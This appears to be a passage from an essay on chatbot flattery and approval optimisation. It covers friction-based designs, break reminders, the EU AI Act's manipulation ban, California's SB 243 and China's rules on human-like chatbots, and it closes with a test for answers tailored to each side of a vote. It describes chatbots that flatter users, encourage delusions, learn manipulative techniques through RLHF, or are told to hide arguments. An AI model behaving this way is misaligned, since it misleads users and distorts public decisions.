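Even a perfectly truthful assistant could leave its users out of practice at making decisions. In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Philipp Koralus proposed that AI agents should behave more like Socrates and ask questions that help people reach their own judgments, instead of nudging them towards an answer. If the manager in the earlier example asked for a message about her colleague's late reports, such an assistant might first ask what reason the colleague would give for the delay. She would then have to do some of the thinking herself.

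Koralus's case for this is philosophical, but there is some experimental support for adding friction. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied people making decisions with an AI's help. Those who had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, or had to wait for it, followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A provider that chose between designs by user approval would therefore tend to drop the most effective ones.

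Providers could let users choose how much an assistant challenges them. Some users seem to want this, since about 45% of people in the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did not choose the sycophantic chatbot. However, they decided after a short trial, and there is little published evidence on whether people keep such a setting for months. Someone who asks for criticism when calm may switch it off during an argument, when it would be most useful. A provider could delay the switch to a gentler setting until the next day. This would sometimes irritate users, but they would have chosen the restriction themselves.

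Tools that show people their own usage are easier to add but probably have less effect. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has displayed reminders to take a break during long sessions. A programmer who works with it for three hours will see them, but Ruth may not, because she settles each decision in five minutes. A monthly summary of the decisions she discussed would suit her better, if she agreed to let the provider compile it.

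Xu and colleagues argue that changing an assistant's manner is also unlikely to be enough, because the harm comes from how a relationship develops and rarely from one bad sentence. A chatbot that writes "I understand, and I am here" and one that coolly offers a list of options can do the same damage if both are always available. Too much friction could also push the users it was meant to help toward less supervised products.

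### Three laws

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

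The article applies to a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a company's lack of intent to mislead does not by itself exempt approval optimisation. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 accept that a system can be manipulative even if nobody meant it to be, and give the example of one that learns manipulative techniques because they succeed in RLHF.

Even so, the harm threshold excludes most of the cases in the argument. Ruth would have to show that she dropped her friend because of the chatbot and that losing the friend was a significant harm. A user whose chatbot encouraged a delusion until he gave away his savings would have a much better case. The Act's preamble allows harm to accumulate over time, which could help someone who received years of bad advice, but they would still have to prove that the advice caused the harm.

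California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is narrower and easier to apply. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must by default show a break reminder at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000.

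An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and features that encourage more use. Legislators removed those provisions, which came closest to addressing approval optimisation. A companion chatbot could meet all the remaining requirements and still agree with everything its adult users tell it.

China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, come closer to addressing dependence. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to replace human contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also prohibited emotional manipulation and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft applied to services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, so an impersonal assistant that agreed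 with everyone might fall outside it. But Cheng and colleagues found flattery just as influential in a machine-like tone as in a warm one.

The same draft forbade content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, as Chinese internet rules usually do. A regulator with that much control over what chatbots say can protect people from a company's influence but also increase the state's influence over them.

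Isolated users could lose some support if cautious providers respond to any of these laws by stopping their chatbots from discussing feelings at all. Special rules for minors are easier to defend, because children may not show in conversation that a chatbot is shaping what they expect of relationships. But these rules require age checks, which can intrude on everyone's privacy and which determined teenagers often get around. SB 243 has been in force for nine months and China's rules for less than three, so there has been little time to see how strictly anyone will enforce them.

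### Harm to a public

These laws work best when there is an identifiable victim, and the vote on the flood barrier may not have one. Suppose the barrier loses by 5,050 votes to 4,950, and flattering answers switched 60 people from yes to no. Without those answers, it would have won by 5,010 to 4,990. Nobody can tell which 60 voters these were, and voting no did not harm most of them. If the river floods, the damage falls on people beside it, some of whom voted for the barrier with a flattering chatbot's encouragement. A court would have to decide how the town would have voted without chatbots, which no record can show.

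Article 5 mentions harm to groups, so its wording does not rule out such a case, but proving one would be extremely difficult. It would be even harder if flattery had changed no votes but had convinced each side that the other was lying, because there would be no distorted decision to point to. Deliberate steering is easier to prosecute because investigators can look for an instruction, such as a company telling its chatbot to conceal the best arguments for a tax.

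A rule can cover this kind of harm more easily if it requires companies to look for risks before anyone is injured. The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which includes the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations. The word "strategic" fits an organised campaign better than a chatbot that gives each voter a different answer because that voter likes it.

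For flattery, a regulator could require a simpler test. Evaluators would ask a chatbot the same question about the barrier twice, once posing as a supporter and once as an opponent, then publish which facts each answer left out. Providers could meet the requirement by making answers less personal, but users would then lose some useful tailoring. The test's main weakness is that somebody has to decide which facts about the barrier belong in both answers. A council that has already promised to build it, or to save the money, should not make that decision.
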